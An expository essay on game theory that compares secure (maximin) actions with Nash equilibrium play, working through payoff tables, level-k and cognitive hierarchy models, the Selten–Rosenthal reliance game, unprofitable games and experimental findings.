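# Secure actions versus equilibrium play when opponents' depth of reasoning is uncertain

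## Secure actions, equilibrium actions and levels of reasoning

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Many of these decisions are between a safe action and one that relies on others. A depositor at a shaky bank can withdraw today and be certain of getting the money, or leave it there and earn more, but only if most other depositors do the same. In many games Nash equilibrium, the field's standard prediction, is for a player to rely on the other player, but people often choose the guaranteed payoff instead. In one much-studied game, a player either accepts a sure payoff or relies on a second player to make a choice that benefits both. Hanaki, Jacquemet and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive ability and the effect of strategic uncertainty*, note that between 20 and 84 per cent of outcomes in experiments on this game fell short of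 the best available to the pair.

Economists explain the choice of a secure action in four ways. It may simply be a sound policy, or it may be the best reply to a population in which some people reason carefully and others don't. It may also be a response to not knowing the probabilities of opponents' actions, or the result of a rule that people apply to their own payoffs without considering the opponent. The observed choice is the same in each case, so telling the explanations apart requires precise terms and a suitable game.

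### Payoffs, best replies and equilibrium

A payoff matrix describes a game between two players who choose at the same time. One player picks a row and the other a column, and the cell where they meet holds both payoffs, the row player's first. In the prisoner's dilemma two suspects each decide whether to stay silent or testify against the other. The lecture notes *Non-Cooperative Games* give it these payoffs:

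| | Silent | Testify |
|---|---|---|
| **Silent** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Testify** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's best reply is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what that player believes about the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, testifying is the best reply whatever a suspect believes, because it yields 3 rather than 2 if the other suspect stays silent, and 1 rather than 0 if the other testifies. An action *strictly dominates* another if its payoff is higher whatever the opponent does. It *weakly dominates* the other if its payoff is never lower and is higher in at least one case.

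A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each of which is a best reply to the other. Mutual testimony is the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, although both suspects would prefer mutual silence. A strategy can be pure, meaning one action for certain, or mixed, meaning a probability for each action. Players evaluate mixed strategies by their expected payoff. John Nash proved in 1951 that if players can randomise, every two-player game with finitely many actions has at least one equilibrium.

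*Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012), a survey of theory and experiments, separates two requirements of equilibrium play. Players must be rational, meaning that each maximises expected payoff given some beliefs, and those beliefs must be correct. Experience with similar games can correct beliefs. In an unfamiliar game, players have to reach correct beliefs by reasoning, and Crawford and colleagues doubt that they usually do.

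Some theorists therefore assume that players are rational but not that their beliefs are correct. An action is 1-rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about the opponent. It is 2-rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief that the opponent will choose a 1-rationalizable action, and so on. In two-player games, the *k*-rationalizable actions are exactly those that survive *k* rounds of deleting strictly dominated strategies. Actions that are only weakly dominated are not deleted, which matters for the reliance game below.

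### The security level

Now suppose a player forms no belief about the opponent and looks only at the worst that could happen. The highest payoff the player can guarantee is the security level:

$$v_i = \max_{s_i}\ \min_{s_{-i}}\ u_i(s_i, s_{-i})$$

Player $i$'s secure strategy is the $s_i$ that maximises the lowest payoff $u_i(s_i, s_{-i})$ the player could get against any opponent strategy $s_{-i}$. It is called the maximin action if only pure strategies are considered, and the maximin strategy if randomising is allowed.

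Randomising can raise the guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, any single sign risks −1. A player who picks each sign with probability one third averages 0 against every opponent. (It is enough to check the opponent's pure actions, since an average over them can't be lower than the worst of them.)

Finding the maximin action requires only the player's own payoffs. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, count this among the attractions of maximin, since equilibrium reasoning requires knowing the opponent's payoffs too. It also means that someone can play maximin without having looked at the opponent's payoffs.

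In one class of games none of this separates maximin from equilibrium. A two-player game is zero-sum if whatever one player wins the other loses. The lecture notes *Strictly Competitive Games* work through a small one, in which the numbers are what the column player pays the row player:

| | Left | Middle | Right | Lowest in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| **Bottom** | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
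| **Highest in column** | 6 | 3 | 5 | |

The row player can guarantee 3 by playing Top. The column player, who loses whatever the row player gains, can limit the loss to 3 by playing Middle. Because the two numbers are equal, these secure actions are also the equilibrium. Against Middle, switching to Bottom would give the row player 2 instead of 3, and against Top, switching to Left or Right would raise the column player's loss to 4 or 5.

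This happens because the game is zero-sum. An opponent who best-replies to you also hurts you as much as possible, so preparing for the worst case amounts to preparing for a rational opponent. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the floor and the cap are always equal when players can use mixed strategies.

Outside zero-sum games, maximin and equilibrium strategies can differ because the opponent's best reply may suit you very well, and the worst case may be something the opponent has no reason to do. Still, no player's payoff in a Nash equilibrium is below that player's security level. An equilibrium strategy is a best reply, so against the opponent's equilibrium strategy it yields at least as much as the maximin strategy would, and the maximin strategy yields at least the security level against anything. But this result applies when both players follow the equilibrium, and a player who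 follows it alone may end up far below the security level.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven give a symmetric game in which the secure and equilibrium actions clearly differ, at least at first sight. Because the game is symmetric, each cell of the payoff table needs only one number, which is what a player earns from the row action when the opponent chooses the column action.

| Own action | Opponent plays x | Opponent plays y | Opponent plays z |
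|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| **y** | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| **z** | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The lowest payoffs from x, y and z are 1, 3 and 4, so z is the maximin action. The only pure-strategy equilibrium is (y, y), which gives each player 5. Two cautious players would both choose z and get 6 each, but (z, z) is not an equilibrium because either could get 7 by switching to x.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven treat the numbers only as rankings and consider only pure strategies. If the numbers are amounts of money, the game also has mixed-strategy equilibria, including one in which each player chooses z with probability 7/8. So whether z counts as a departure from equilibrium depends partly on which equilibrium the theorist meant.

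### The reliance game

The game in the experiments that Hanaki and colleagues describe goes back to Reinhard Selten and Robert Rosenthal. Player A chooses L, which pays A a fixed sum, or R, which relies on player B. Player B chooses l or r. Two versions matter most:

| | Version 1: l | Version 1: r | Version 2: l | Version 2: r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | 9.75, 3.00 | 9.75, 3.00 | 8.50, 3.00 | 8.50, 3.00 |
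| **R** | 3.00, 4.75 | 10.00, 5.00 | 6.50, 4.75 | 10.00, 5.00 |

If A plays L, B gets 3 either way. If A plays R, B gets 5 from r and 4.75 from l, so r weakly dominates l. If A expects r, A should play R, which gives 10 instead of 9.75 or 8.50. The pair (R, r) is an equilibrium, and it is efficient because each player gets their highest payoff in the matrix.

A's maximin action is nonetheless L. Its worst payoff is 9.75 against 3 for R in version 1, and 8.50 against 6.50 in version 2. Randomising doesn't help, because any weight on R lowers A's payoff if B plays l. Relying on B is riskier in version 1, where A could gain 0.25 or lose 6.75, so A has to be very sure that B won't play l before R has the higher expected payoff. In version 2 the possible gain is 1.50 and the possible loss 2.00.

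The pair (L, l) is also an equilibrium. If B plays l, A does best with L, and if A plays L, B earns the same from l and r. The equilibrium depends on that indifference, because l never earns B more than r and earns less if A plays R. Most theorists reject it for that reason. The case against it is stronger when B moves second and sees A's choice, as in some versions of the experiment, because a B who has seen R earns 5 from r and 4.75 from l.

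Even risk dominance, a criterion meant to pick out the safer of two equilibria, favours (R, r). John Harsanyi and Selten proposed multiplying together what each player would lose by abandoning an equilibrium alone, and choosing the equilibrium with the larger product. At (L, l) B loses nothing by switching, so the product is zero. A's possible loss of 6.75 therefore doesn't affect the comparison, and the criterion doesn't measure the risk that A faces.

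Rationality alone doesn't lead A to choose R. Because r only weakly dominates l, l is a best reply if B is certain that A will play L, and L is a best reply to l. So A can believe that B will play l because B expects L, that B expects L because B thinks A expects l, and so on without end, with no one in the chain being irrational. Crawford and colleagues call such a structure a "helix" of beliefs and consider most helices unrealistic. This one fails as soon as B gives R any positive probability. Still, to choose R with confidence, A has to believe both that B is rational and that B doesn't treat R as impossible.

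### Levels of reasoning

The level-k model describes how far people reason when they don't reach equilibrium. It starts from a level-0 player, who chooses without thinking strategically, usually picking each action with equal probability. A level-1 player best-replies to level 0, a level-2 player best-replies to level 1, and so on. Everyone above level 0 is rational in the sense of maximising against some belief, so any mistakes come from that belief being too simple. Level-0 players don't have to exist. Crawford and colleagues interpret level 0 as a level-1 player's picture of other people, and report that the estimated share of real level-0 players is usually zero or small, with most people at levels 1 and 2 and perhaps some at 3.

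The best-known evidence comes from guessing games. Each player chooses a number between 0 and 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Random guesses average 50, so a level-1 player chooses 33, a level-2 player 22 and a level-3 player about 15. In equilibrium, everyone chooses 0. Among more than 7,500 volunteers recruited through newspapers, guesses clustered around the numbers this pattern implies. Across such experiments, few people chose 0 in the first round.

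The cognitive hierarchy model changes what players above level 1 believe. In Camerer, Ho and Chong's *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, a level-*k* player best-replies to a mix of all lower levels in their true relative proportions. The proportions usually follow a Poisson distribution, whose only parameter is the average level. An average of 1.5 fits data from many games.

The x, y, z game shows how much this matters when the numbers are now read as money. Against a level-0 player who picks each action a third of the time, x averages 3.33, y averages 5.67 and z averages 6, so a level-1 player chooses z. In the level-k model, a level-2 player is certain that the opponent will choose z, and so chooses x and expects 7. A level-3 player is certain that the opponent will choose x, and so chooses y and expects 9. Every higher level also chooses y.

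In the cognitive hierarchy with an average level of 1.5, a level-2 player thinks the opponent is level 0 with probability 0.4 and level 1 with probability 0.6. With these beliefs, the average payoff is 5.53 for x, 4.07 for y and still 6 for z, so the player chooses z. A level-3 player also chooses z, but it is only slightly better than x, with an average of 6 against 5.99.

| Player's level | Choice in the level-k model | Choice in the cognitive hierarchy (average level 1.5) |
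|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | z |
| 2 | x | z |
| 3 | y | z |

The level-2 players in the two models have reasoned equally far, but one is sure of the opponent's level and the other isn't. The player who is sure gets 7 if right. But x beats z only for a player who puts the chance of facing level 1 rather than level 0 above 8 in 11, or about 73 per cent. Below that, the maximin action is also the best reply. The players in the right-hand column choose the secure action because it maximises their average payoff, not because they are cautious by temperament.

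Strategic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what the other player will do, can arise with or without uncertainty about that player's level of reasoning. A level-1 player is certain of the opponent's level but very uncertain about the opponent's action, because level 0 chooses at random. A cognitive-hierarchy player at level 2 or above is uncertain about the level itself. Both players still have definite probabilities to work with. A player who can't assign probabilities to the levels faces ambiguity, which requires a different theory.

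Neither model allows players to believe that their opponent reasons as deeply as they do, or more deeply. Crawford and colleagues defend this restriction because a player who allows for equals has to find a self-consistent set of beliefs, and they argue that this difficulty is the main reason people fail to play equilibrium. They also suspect that people stop at low levels mostly because they expect others to stop there, rather than because they can't reason further, though they call the evidence inconclusive. If they are right, a person's level in a given game depends largely on how deeply that person expects others to reason.

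### Which games can expose a motive

When the secure action is the only equilibrium action, choosing it doesn't show how a player reasoned. This is the case in the prisoner's dilemma and in zero-sum games with a pure equilibrium, such as the Top and Middle example. The lecture notes *Regret Minimization and Security Strategies* prove that a dominant action, one at least as good as every alternative whatever the opponent does, is always a maximin action. A suspect who testifies might be cautious, be a level-1 or a level-5 player, have worked out the equilibrium, or have looked only at their own payoffs. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) point out the same problem with analysing repeated prisoner's dilemmas one round at a time. Every level from 1 upwards defects, so the levels can't be distinguished from the data.

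Many other games have several equilibria, with the secure action in one of them. *Regret Minimization and Security Strategies* has a striking case:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Top with Left is an equilibrium, and so is Bottom with Right. The row player's maximin action is Bottom, which guarantees at least 1. The column player's is Left, so two cautious players end up with 1 each, worse than either equilibrium. But a row player who chooses Bottom may not be cautious. She may expect the column player to choose Right, to which Bottom is the best reply. Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each would like the other to swerve, has the same ambiguity. Swerving is the maximin action, and it is also the best reply for anyone who expects the other driver not to swerve. In games like these, an experimenter can infer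 motive from a secure choice only by also knowing what the player expected.

The reliance game is more useful, because L lies outside the equilibrium that a theorist would predict. (L, l) is technically an equilibrium too, but paying B 3.10 instead of 3.00 for playing r after L would eliminate it. Then r would strictly dominate l, and no A who is sure that B is rational and cares only about money could justify L. In the version that experimenters actually use, the endless chain of beliefs still provides a weak justification for L, but few people are likely to choose L for that reason.

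So if A plays L, either A thinks l is likely enough to give L the higher expected payoff, or A isn't maximizing expected payoff against a definite belief. Doubt about how carefully B thinks is a case of the first. Pessimism about unknown odds and following a rule that ignores B are cases of the second. We can't tell which explanation is right from the choice of L alone.

Gill and Rosokha ran into this problem in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where 394 students each chose a plan for the whole game from a list of ten. Two students may both plan to defect in every round but reason at different levels, one because she thinks others pick their plans at random and the other because she thinks everyone else will defect. Gill and Rosokha could tell such students apart only because the students had also been asked what they expected others to choose. In the reliance game, an experimenter can ask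 A the same question, or can control A's beliefs by replacing B with a computer that always plays r and telling A so.

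## The case for a guaranteed payoff over equilibrium play

In the reliance game, A gives up a chance of something better by choosing L, if only an extra 0.25. In some games a player who insists on security gives up even less. Take this one:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

No cell is an equilibrium. From Top and Left, the row player would switch to Bottom, the column player would then switch to Right, the row player back to Top, and the column player back to Left. The only equilibrium is mixed. Each player's probabilities must leave the other indifferent, because players randomise between two actions only if both give the same average payoff. If the row player chooses Top with probability $p$, the column player averages $6p$ from Left and $4 - 2p$ from Right, which are equal when $p$ is one half. The same calculation for the column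 player's probabilities also gives one half, and each player averages 3.

But the row player's half-and-half mix yields 3 only if the column player mixes half and half too. It averages 4 against Left and 2 against Right. If the row player instead chooses Top three quarters of the time, the average is 3 against Left (¾ × 2 + ¼ × 6) and 3 against Right (¾ × 4 + ¼ × 0). This is the maximin mix, and the security level is therefore 3, exactly what the equilibrium pays. The column player can also guarantee 3, by choosing Left a quarter of the time. (The guarantee is of an average. On any single play the row player may still end up with 0.)

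Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (2025), in *Learning in unprofitable games*, call a game unprofitable if no player gets more than their maximin payoff in equilibrium. Several prominent theorists have preferred maximin to equilibrium in these games. Harsanyi (1966), in *A General Theory of Rational Behavior in Game Situations*, wanted a theory that would give a unique answer for every game, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory doesn't do outside the zero-sum case. According to Ismail (2014), in *Maximin equilibrium*, one of Harsanyi's postulates about rational behavior is that players in unprofitable games should use their maximin strategies.

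Hargreaves Heap and Seven rework an example that Harsanyi discussed in 1964. The equilibrium gives player 1 an average payoff of 1.5, and a maximin mix guarantees the same amount. If player 2 departs from equilibrium in the wrong direction, player 1's equilibrium mix averages only 0.4.

Aumann and Maschler's *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* (1972) is mainly about whether minimax play is still convincing in zero-sum games that unfold move by move. On unprofitable games, they were more tentative than Harsanyi. According to Ismail, they didn't know what to recommend, though maximin seemed preferable to them. By 1985 Aumann was firmer, finding it "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies".

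The equilibrium mix yields more than 3 whenever the column player chooses Left more than half the time, but equilibrium reasoning gives the row player no grounds for expecting that. At most, it justifies expecting an even split, against which both mixes yield 3.

### When the guarantee equals the equilibrium payoff

For games with two actions each, the condition is easy to state. Write the row player's payoffs as $a, b$ in the top row and $c, d$ in the bottom row. In a fully mixed equilibrium, one in which both players use both actions, the column player chooses Left with the probability $q$ that leaves the row player indifferent:

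$$qa + (1-q)b = qc + (1-q)d$$

Solving for $q$ and substituting it back gives the row player's equilibrium payoff:

$$v = \frac{ad - bc}{a - b - c + d}$$

In the game above, this is −24 divided by −8, or 3. The mix that gives the row player the same payoff against both columns solves $pa + (1-p)c = pb + (1-p)d$, and that payoff is also $v$. This mix is the maximin strategy if the row player's own payoffs have no saddle point, a number that is both the lowest in its row and the highest in its column.

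The coincidence arises because the column player's equilibrium probabilities depend only on the row player's payoffs. At a fully mixed equilibrium, a self-interested column player must keep the row player indifferent, which is also how a hostile one would hold the row player's payoff down. The row player's own equilibrium probabilities depend on the column player's payoffs, so they do nothing to protect the row player.

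When a player's payoff matrix has a saddle point, the mixed equilibrium can give that player more on average than the secure action guarantees. In Chicken, suppose each driver gets 0 if both swerve, −1 for swerving alone, 1 for going straight alone and −10 in a crash. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 0.9 and gets −0.1 on average. Always swerving guarantees only −1, which is the saddle point.

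A fully mixed equilibrium can also coexist with better ones. If two people each get 1 for choosing the same one of two actions, and 0 otherwise, randomising evenly guarantees each of them one half, which is also the mixed equilibrium payoff. But both would earn 1 by coordinating, so the game isn't unprofitable. Holler characterised the two-action games in 1990. *Maximin play in completely mixed strategic games* (Pruzhansky, 2013) builds on a proof that maximin strategies can guarantee the equilibrium payoff in a much wider class of games with fully mixed equilibria.

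### Why maximin play doesn't confirm itself

The usual defence of equilibrium is that a player who expects it can't gain by deviating. Suppose instead that everyone accepts Harsanyi's advice to play maximin. The column player, expecting the row player to choose Top three quarters of the time, averages 4.5 from Left and 2.5 from Right, and so should play Left for certain. The row player, expecting Right three quarters of the time, averages 3.5 from Top, compared with 3 from the maximin mix. A row player who foresees the column player's switch to Left can earn 6 from Bottom. Each player therefore has a reason to abandon maximin if they expect the other to follow it. This problem doesn't arise with the half-and-half equilibrium mix, since a player who expects it can't do better by switching.

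This objection is weaker than it first seems. If the column player predicts the maximin mix and switches to Left, the row player still averages 3. The strategy's appeal was always that the row player loses nothing by being predicted. Expecting equilibrium play also gives the row player no positive reason to follow it, because every strategy, including the maximin mix, averages 3 against an opponent who mixes half and half.

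Maximin is harder to defend if the row player holds any other belief. If the player thinks Left has probability $q$, Top averages $4 - 2q$ and Bottom averages $6q$. Unless $q$ is exactly one half, one of these exceeds the 3 that maximin guarantees, so a player with any definite view other than even odds should choose one of the pure actions. (The same calculation counts against the half-and-half mix, which is also a best reply only at even odds.) The case for maximin therefore depends on the player having no such view, or not trusting it enough to bet on it. Models of pessimism under unknown odds try to make that idea precise.

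Ismail raises a different objection, using a game with the same best replies as one of Aumann and Maschler's. Originally each player has actions *a* and *b*, and equilibrium and maximin both pay the row player 3 and the column player 4. Ismail then adds a third action, *trick*, with ε standing for some tiny amount:

| | a | b | trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 5, 1 | 1, 5 | −ε, 0 |
| **b** | 1, 13 | 5, 1 | −ε, 0 |
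| **trick** | 0, −ε | 0, −ε | 0, 0 |

The old equilibrium is still an equilibrium, because switching to *trick* would lower either player's payoff by 3 or more. But *trick* is now the only maximin action, since it guarantees 0 and the others can lose ε. A strict maximin player gives up an average of 3 to avoid a loss of perhaps a cent, which would occur only if the opponent gave up far more. Harsanyi's postulate doesn't require this, because it covers only unprofitable games and the new game is no longer one. Still, adding *trick*, which neither player has any reason to use, has removed the whole case for the old maximin mix.

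### What maximin players actually earn

A security level is a floor, and a player may end up well above it. Hargreaves Heap and Seven compare what people who follow each rule would actually earn. Here is a symmetric game that Seven (2026), in *Maximin vs Nash*, posted to an online forum for decision theorists. Each cell is what a player earns from the row action:

| Own action | Opponent plays x | Opponent plays y | Opponent plays z |
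|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| **y** | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| **z** | 8 | 4 | 3 |

In the only equilibrium, each player plays x half the time and y and z a quarter of the time each, for an expected payoff of 5.75. The maximin mix is y with probability 5/8 and z with probability 3/8, and it guarantees an expected payoff of 5.5. When the economist Karl Schlag objected on the forum that a maximin payoff can't exceed an equilibrium payoff, Seven agreed that the guaranteed payoff can't. But two maximin players average 6.125 against each other.

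| Strategy | Against the equilibrium mix | Against the maximin mix | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium mix** | 5.75 | 5.625 | 2.5 |
| **Maximin mix** | 5.75 | 6.125 | 5.5 |

Hargreaves Heap and Seven challenge an old evolutionary argument, associated with Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman, that competition weeds out anyone who doesn't maximise. In a population of only maximin players and equilibrium players, meeting at random, the maximin players do better.

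The restriction to two types matters a great deal, because nobody in that population adjusts to the opponent. Someone who recognised the maximin mix would play y and average 7.63, while the maximin player would average 6.50. In the other x, y, z game, from the previous section, the maximin player comes out ahead. The best reply to the maximin action z is x, which earns 7 and gives the maximin player 8. Whether maximin players outscore opponents who best-reply to them therefore depends on the game. How the rule does against the populations found in laboratories is an empirical question.

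Equilibrium players also don't always reach an equilibrium. One of Hargreaves Heap and Seven's games has two equilibria, one paying the players 4 and 2 and the other 3 and 5, and neither player gets anything if they aim for different ones. If each player picks between the two equilibrium actions at random, both average 1.75, less than the 2 each could have guaranteed.

In two-action games, maximin play never beats every equilibrium for both players. Once one player has a third action, maximin can do so, and the games where this happens make up a positive share of all possible payoff tables. Small changes to the payoffs don't overturn the ranking. This is stronger than the result Seven announced in April, that games favouring maximin and games favouring equilibrium form infinite sets of the same size. But games in which an equilibrium beats all maximin play are robust in the same way, and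 they exist even when each player has only two actions. Among symmetric three-action games with ranked payoffs, neither rule does better overall.

Transfers that a player can't influence may change their maximin strategy without changing the equilibrium. In the first game, suppose an outsider pays the row player 1 whenever the column player chooses Left and fines the row player 1 whenever the column player chooses Right. These transfers don't change the row player's best reply to any strategy, so the equilibrium is still half and half and still pays 3. But Top now pays 3 for certain and Bottom pays 7 or −1, so the maximin strategy has changed from a mix to Top. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that, for any equilibrium of any finite two-player game, suitable transfers can make some single action guarantee each player the equilibrium payoff.

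The transfers are irrelevant to someone with definite beliefs, but they can give someone who wants security a guaranteed payoff instead of an uncertain one. I think the dispute is over whether a reasonable person should care about the transfers, and no payoff comparison can settle that.

### Compromises between the two

Equilibrium play assumes a fully rational opponent, while maximin play protects against one who will do the most damage possible. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) combines the two. With probability ε the opponent does whatever hurts you most, and otherwise the opponent best-replies to you. You best-reply to this combination. Ganzfried proves that such an equilibrium always exists by treating the hostile and rational versions of each player as separate players in a larger game and applying Nash's theorem.

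In the version of Chicken above, the equilibrium mix remains a safe-equilibrium strategy as long as ε is at most 0.1. Above that, the safe-equilibrium strategy is to swerve for certain. You are willing to mix only if the other driver goes straight exactly 10 per cent of the time, and a hostile driver always goes straight. If 4 per cent of drivers are hostile, rational drivers can go straight just often enough to bring the total to 10 per cent. If more than 10 per cent are hostile, the total is above 10 per cent whatever rational drivers do, so swerving is strictly better.

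This means that the rational opponent has to know how common hostile opponents are and offset them exactly, which is a lot to ask. It also makes safe equilibrium slow to give up the Nash strategy. Ganzfried's second example has a defender protecting one of three targets and an attacker choosing one to attack:

| Chance that the attacker is hostile | Defender's probabilities for the three targets | Defender's worst case |
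|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.314 (equilibrium mix) | 0.31, 0.47, 0.22 | −3.06 |
| 0.314 to 0.569 | 0.44, 0.37, 0.19 | −1.77 |
| 0.569 and above (maximin mix) | 0.61, 0.01, 0.37 | −0.96 |

The middle strategy is neither the equilibrium mix nor the maximin mix, so safe equilibrium does more than switch between them. But the ordinary equilibrium of this game gives the defender −0.96, the same as the maximin mix guarantees, so Aumann's complaint applies in full. With a 30 per cent chance of a hostile attacker, the safe-equilibrium strategy still exposes the defender to a loss of 3.06 and yields no more on average than the maximin mix.

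*One for all, all for one* (Ismail, 2020) proposes the optimin criterion for evaluating a tacit agreement to play a particular pair of strategies. Each player's worst case is the lowest payoff they could get by keeping to the agreement if the other player either keeps to it too or breaks it *profitably*. Deviations that would hurt the player making them don't count. An agreement satisfies the criterion if no other agreement would raise one player's worst case without lowering the other's.

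In the reliance game, if the players agree on R and r, B can't gain by switching to l, which would cut B's payoff from 5 to 4.75. Their worst cases are then 10 for A and 5 for B, the most each can earn. So (R, r) is the only agreement that satisfies the criterion, and the possible loss of 6.75 that makes R look dangerous no longer counts. Similarly, *trick* no longer drives out everything else, because the opponent would lose by playing it.

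Optimin can also differ from equilibrium, as in this example from Ismail. The game is symmetric, with Left, Centre and Right corresponding to Top, Middle and Bottom, so the table gives only the row player's payoffs.

| Row player's payoff | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| **Middle** | 105 | 95 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 210 | 5 |

The only equilibrium is Bottom and Right, which gives each player 5. Every action guarantees only 0, so maximin over single actions does not favour any of them. If the players agree on Top and Left, the column player's only profitable deviation is to Centre, which leaves the row player with 100. The row player's only profitable deviation likewise leaves the column player with 100. The agreement therefore gives each player at least 100 even if the other deviates profitably, and it is the only agreement that satisfies the criterion.

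But a column player who thinks one step further expects the row player to break the agreement by playing Middle. The best reply to Middle is Right, which gives the column player 210, but a row player who has kept to Top then gets 0. Optimin protects players against an opponent who exploits the agreement but not against one who expects them to exploit it, so its safety also depends on how many steps ahead the opponent thinks.

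### How people play unprofitable games

The argument for maximin should be most persuasive in unprofitable games. In *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, Morgan and Sefton (2002) had people play two such games, each with three actions per player. The equilibrium strategy was riskier in one game than in the other. Neither equilibrium nor maximin accounted for more than 53 per cent of choices in either game. Even the better prediction was weak, since a random choice would match any given action a third of the time. Morgan and Sefton conclude that the doubts about equilibrium were justified, but that it was wrong to claim people would therefore play maximin.

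How well each strategy did relative to the other depended on how risky the equilibrium strategy was, so the players were responding to the size of the possible loss. Neither equilibrium reasoning nor pure maximin play would take that into account. The tension between the two strategies also lasted to the end of the experiment. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer offer a theoretical reason to expect this. In their models of learning and evolution in a class of three-action unprofitable games, neither the pure equilibrium nor the pure maximin strategy was stable. In some cases play cycles around the mixed equilibrium indefinitely, much as it cycles through the four cells of the first game.

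Mixed strategies can be hard to detect in these experiments because the experimenter usually sees only single actions. *Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game* reports a two-action experiment that avoids this problem by letting subjects choose the probabilities themselves. Their choices were far from both the equilibrium mix and the maximin mix, but their average choices fitted quantal response equilibrium well. In that model, players choose better-paying actions more often but don't always choose the best one, and they expect their opponents to do the same.

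## Secure actions as best replies to a mix of reasoning levels

A player who expects the opponent to make mistakes can choose the secure action without having a taste for safety. Rosenthal conjectured in 1981 that people would hesitate to rely on others to maximise their own payoffs. Beard and Beil (1994) tested the idea in *Do People Rely on the Self-Interested Maximization of Others* and found that apparently rational people were often unwilling to rely on an opponent's self-interest, although opponents nearly always acted on it. On this account, a player A who chooses L in the reliance game is making a best reply to a belief about what B will do.

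### How sure A has to be

Let $p$ be the probability A gives to B playing r. Write $s$ for the sure payoff from L, $g$ for the good payoff when A relies and B plays r, and $b$ for the bad payoff when A relies and B plays l. Relying has the higher expected payoff if

$$pg + (1-p)b > s, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{s-b}{g-b}$$

The threshold is 6.75/7, or 96.4 per cent, in version 1 of the reliance game and 2/3.5, or 57.1 per cent, in version 2. So an A who thinks r has a 90 per cent chance should choose L in version 1, where relying averages 9.30 and L gives a sure 9.75, but R in version 2, where relying averages 9.65 and L gives 8.50.

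In the experiments of Hanaki and colleagues, Bs chose r about 81 per cent of the time in both versions, which is between the two thresholds. Against those Bs, relying averaged about 8.67 in version 1, more than a euro less than the sure payoff of 9.75, but about 9.34 in version 2. Taking the sure payoff in version 1 was therefore the right choice against these Bs, even though the equilibrium is (R, r).

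### From doubt about actions to doubt about depth

The threshold is the same whatever A's reason for doubting that B will pick r. Suppose that a level-0 B picks l or r by tossing a coin and that every other B picks r. If A thinks the chance of facing a level-0 B is $q$, the chance of l is $q/2$. L is the better choice once $q$ exceeds 1 in 14 in version 1, or 6 in 7 in version 2. One level-0 player among ten possible opponents is therefore enough to justify the secure action in version 1, while eight are not enough in version 2.

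A level-1 A, for whom $q$ is 1, chooses L in both versions, though only narrowly in version 2, where R averages 8.25 and L pays 8.50. In the level-k model, a level-2 A is certain of facing a level-1 B. That B expects A to choose at random, so B picks r, which averages 4, over l, which averages 3.875. The level-2 A therefore chooses R in both versions, and would still do so if the sure payoff were 9.99.

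*S Equilibrium* (2023) makes a general criticism of this kind of certainty. It compares two games for which the level-k model makes identical predictions, although a much wider range of beliefs justifies a particular action in one than in the other. Players' average beliefs did not differ significantly between the games, but more of their beliefs fell inside the wider range than inside the narrower one. The two versions of the reliance game differ in the same way, since 43 per cent of the possible values of $p$ justify relying in version 2 and under 4 per cent do in version 1.

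In the level-k model, a level-2 B is certain that A is level 1 and will play L, which gives B a payoff of 3 from either l or r. If B breaks the tie with a coin flip, a level-3 A should, oddly, go back to L. The cognitive hierarchy model avoids the tie because every B above level 0 puts some probability on a level-0 A who might play R, and any chance of R makes r strictly better than l.

### Predicted reliance with an average level of 1.5

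In the cognitive hierarchy model, Camerer and colleagues write $f(h)$ for the true share of level-$h$ players. A level-$k$ player believes that the share is

$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} f(l)}, \qquad f(h) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^h}{h!}$$

where $\tau$ is the average level. As $k$ rises these beliefs approach the truth, but a player at any level keeps some doubt about facing someone careless. The table below is an original calculation that applies this formula to the reliance game with $\tau = 1.5$. The population shares are those that Berger, De Silva and Fellner-Röhling (2016), in *Cognitive Hierarchies in the Minimizer Game*, give for the same average.

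| A's level | Share of players | A's estimate that B is level 0 | A's estimate that B plays r | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 22.3% | none | none | random | random |
| **1** | 33.5% | 100% | 50% | L | L |
| **2** | 25.1% | 40% | 80% | L | R |
| **3** | 12.6% | 28% | 86% | L | R |
| **4 and above** | 6.6% | 22–24% | 88–89% | L | R |

In version 1 only half of the level-0 players rely, about 11 per cent of all As. In version 2 everyone from level 2 upwards relies as well, which brings the total to about 55 per cent. In the first round, before anyone had experience of the game, Hanaki and colleagues found 23 per cent reliance in version 1 and 50 per cent in version 2. The model's prediction is close to the observed figure in version 2. It correctly predicts less reliance in version 1, but only about half the observed amount, and all of that comes from people choosing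 at random.

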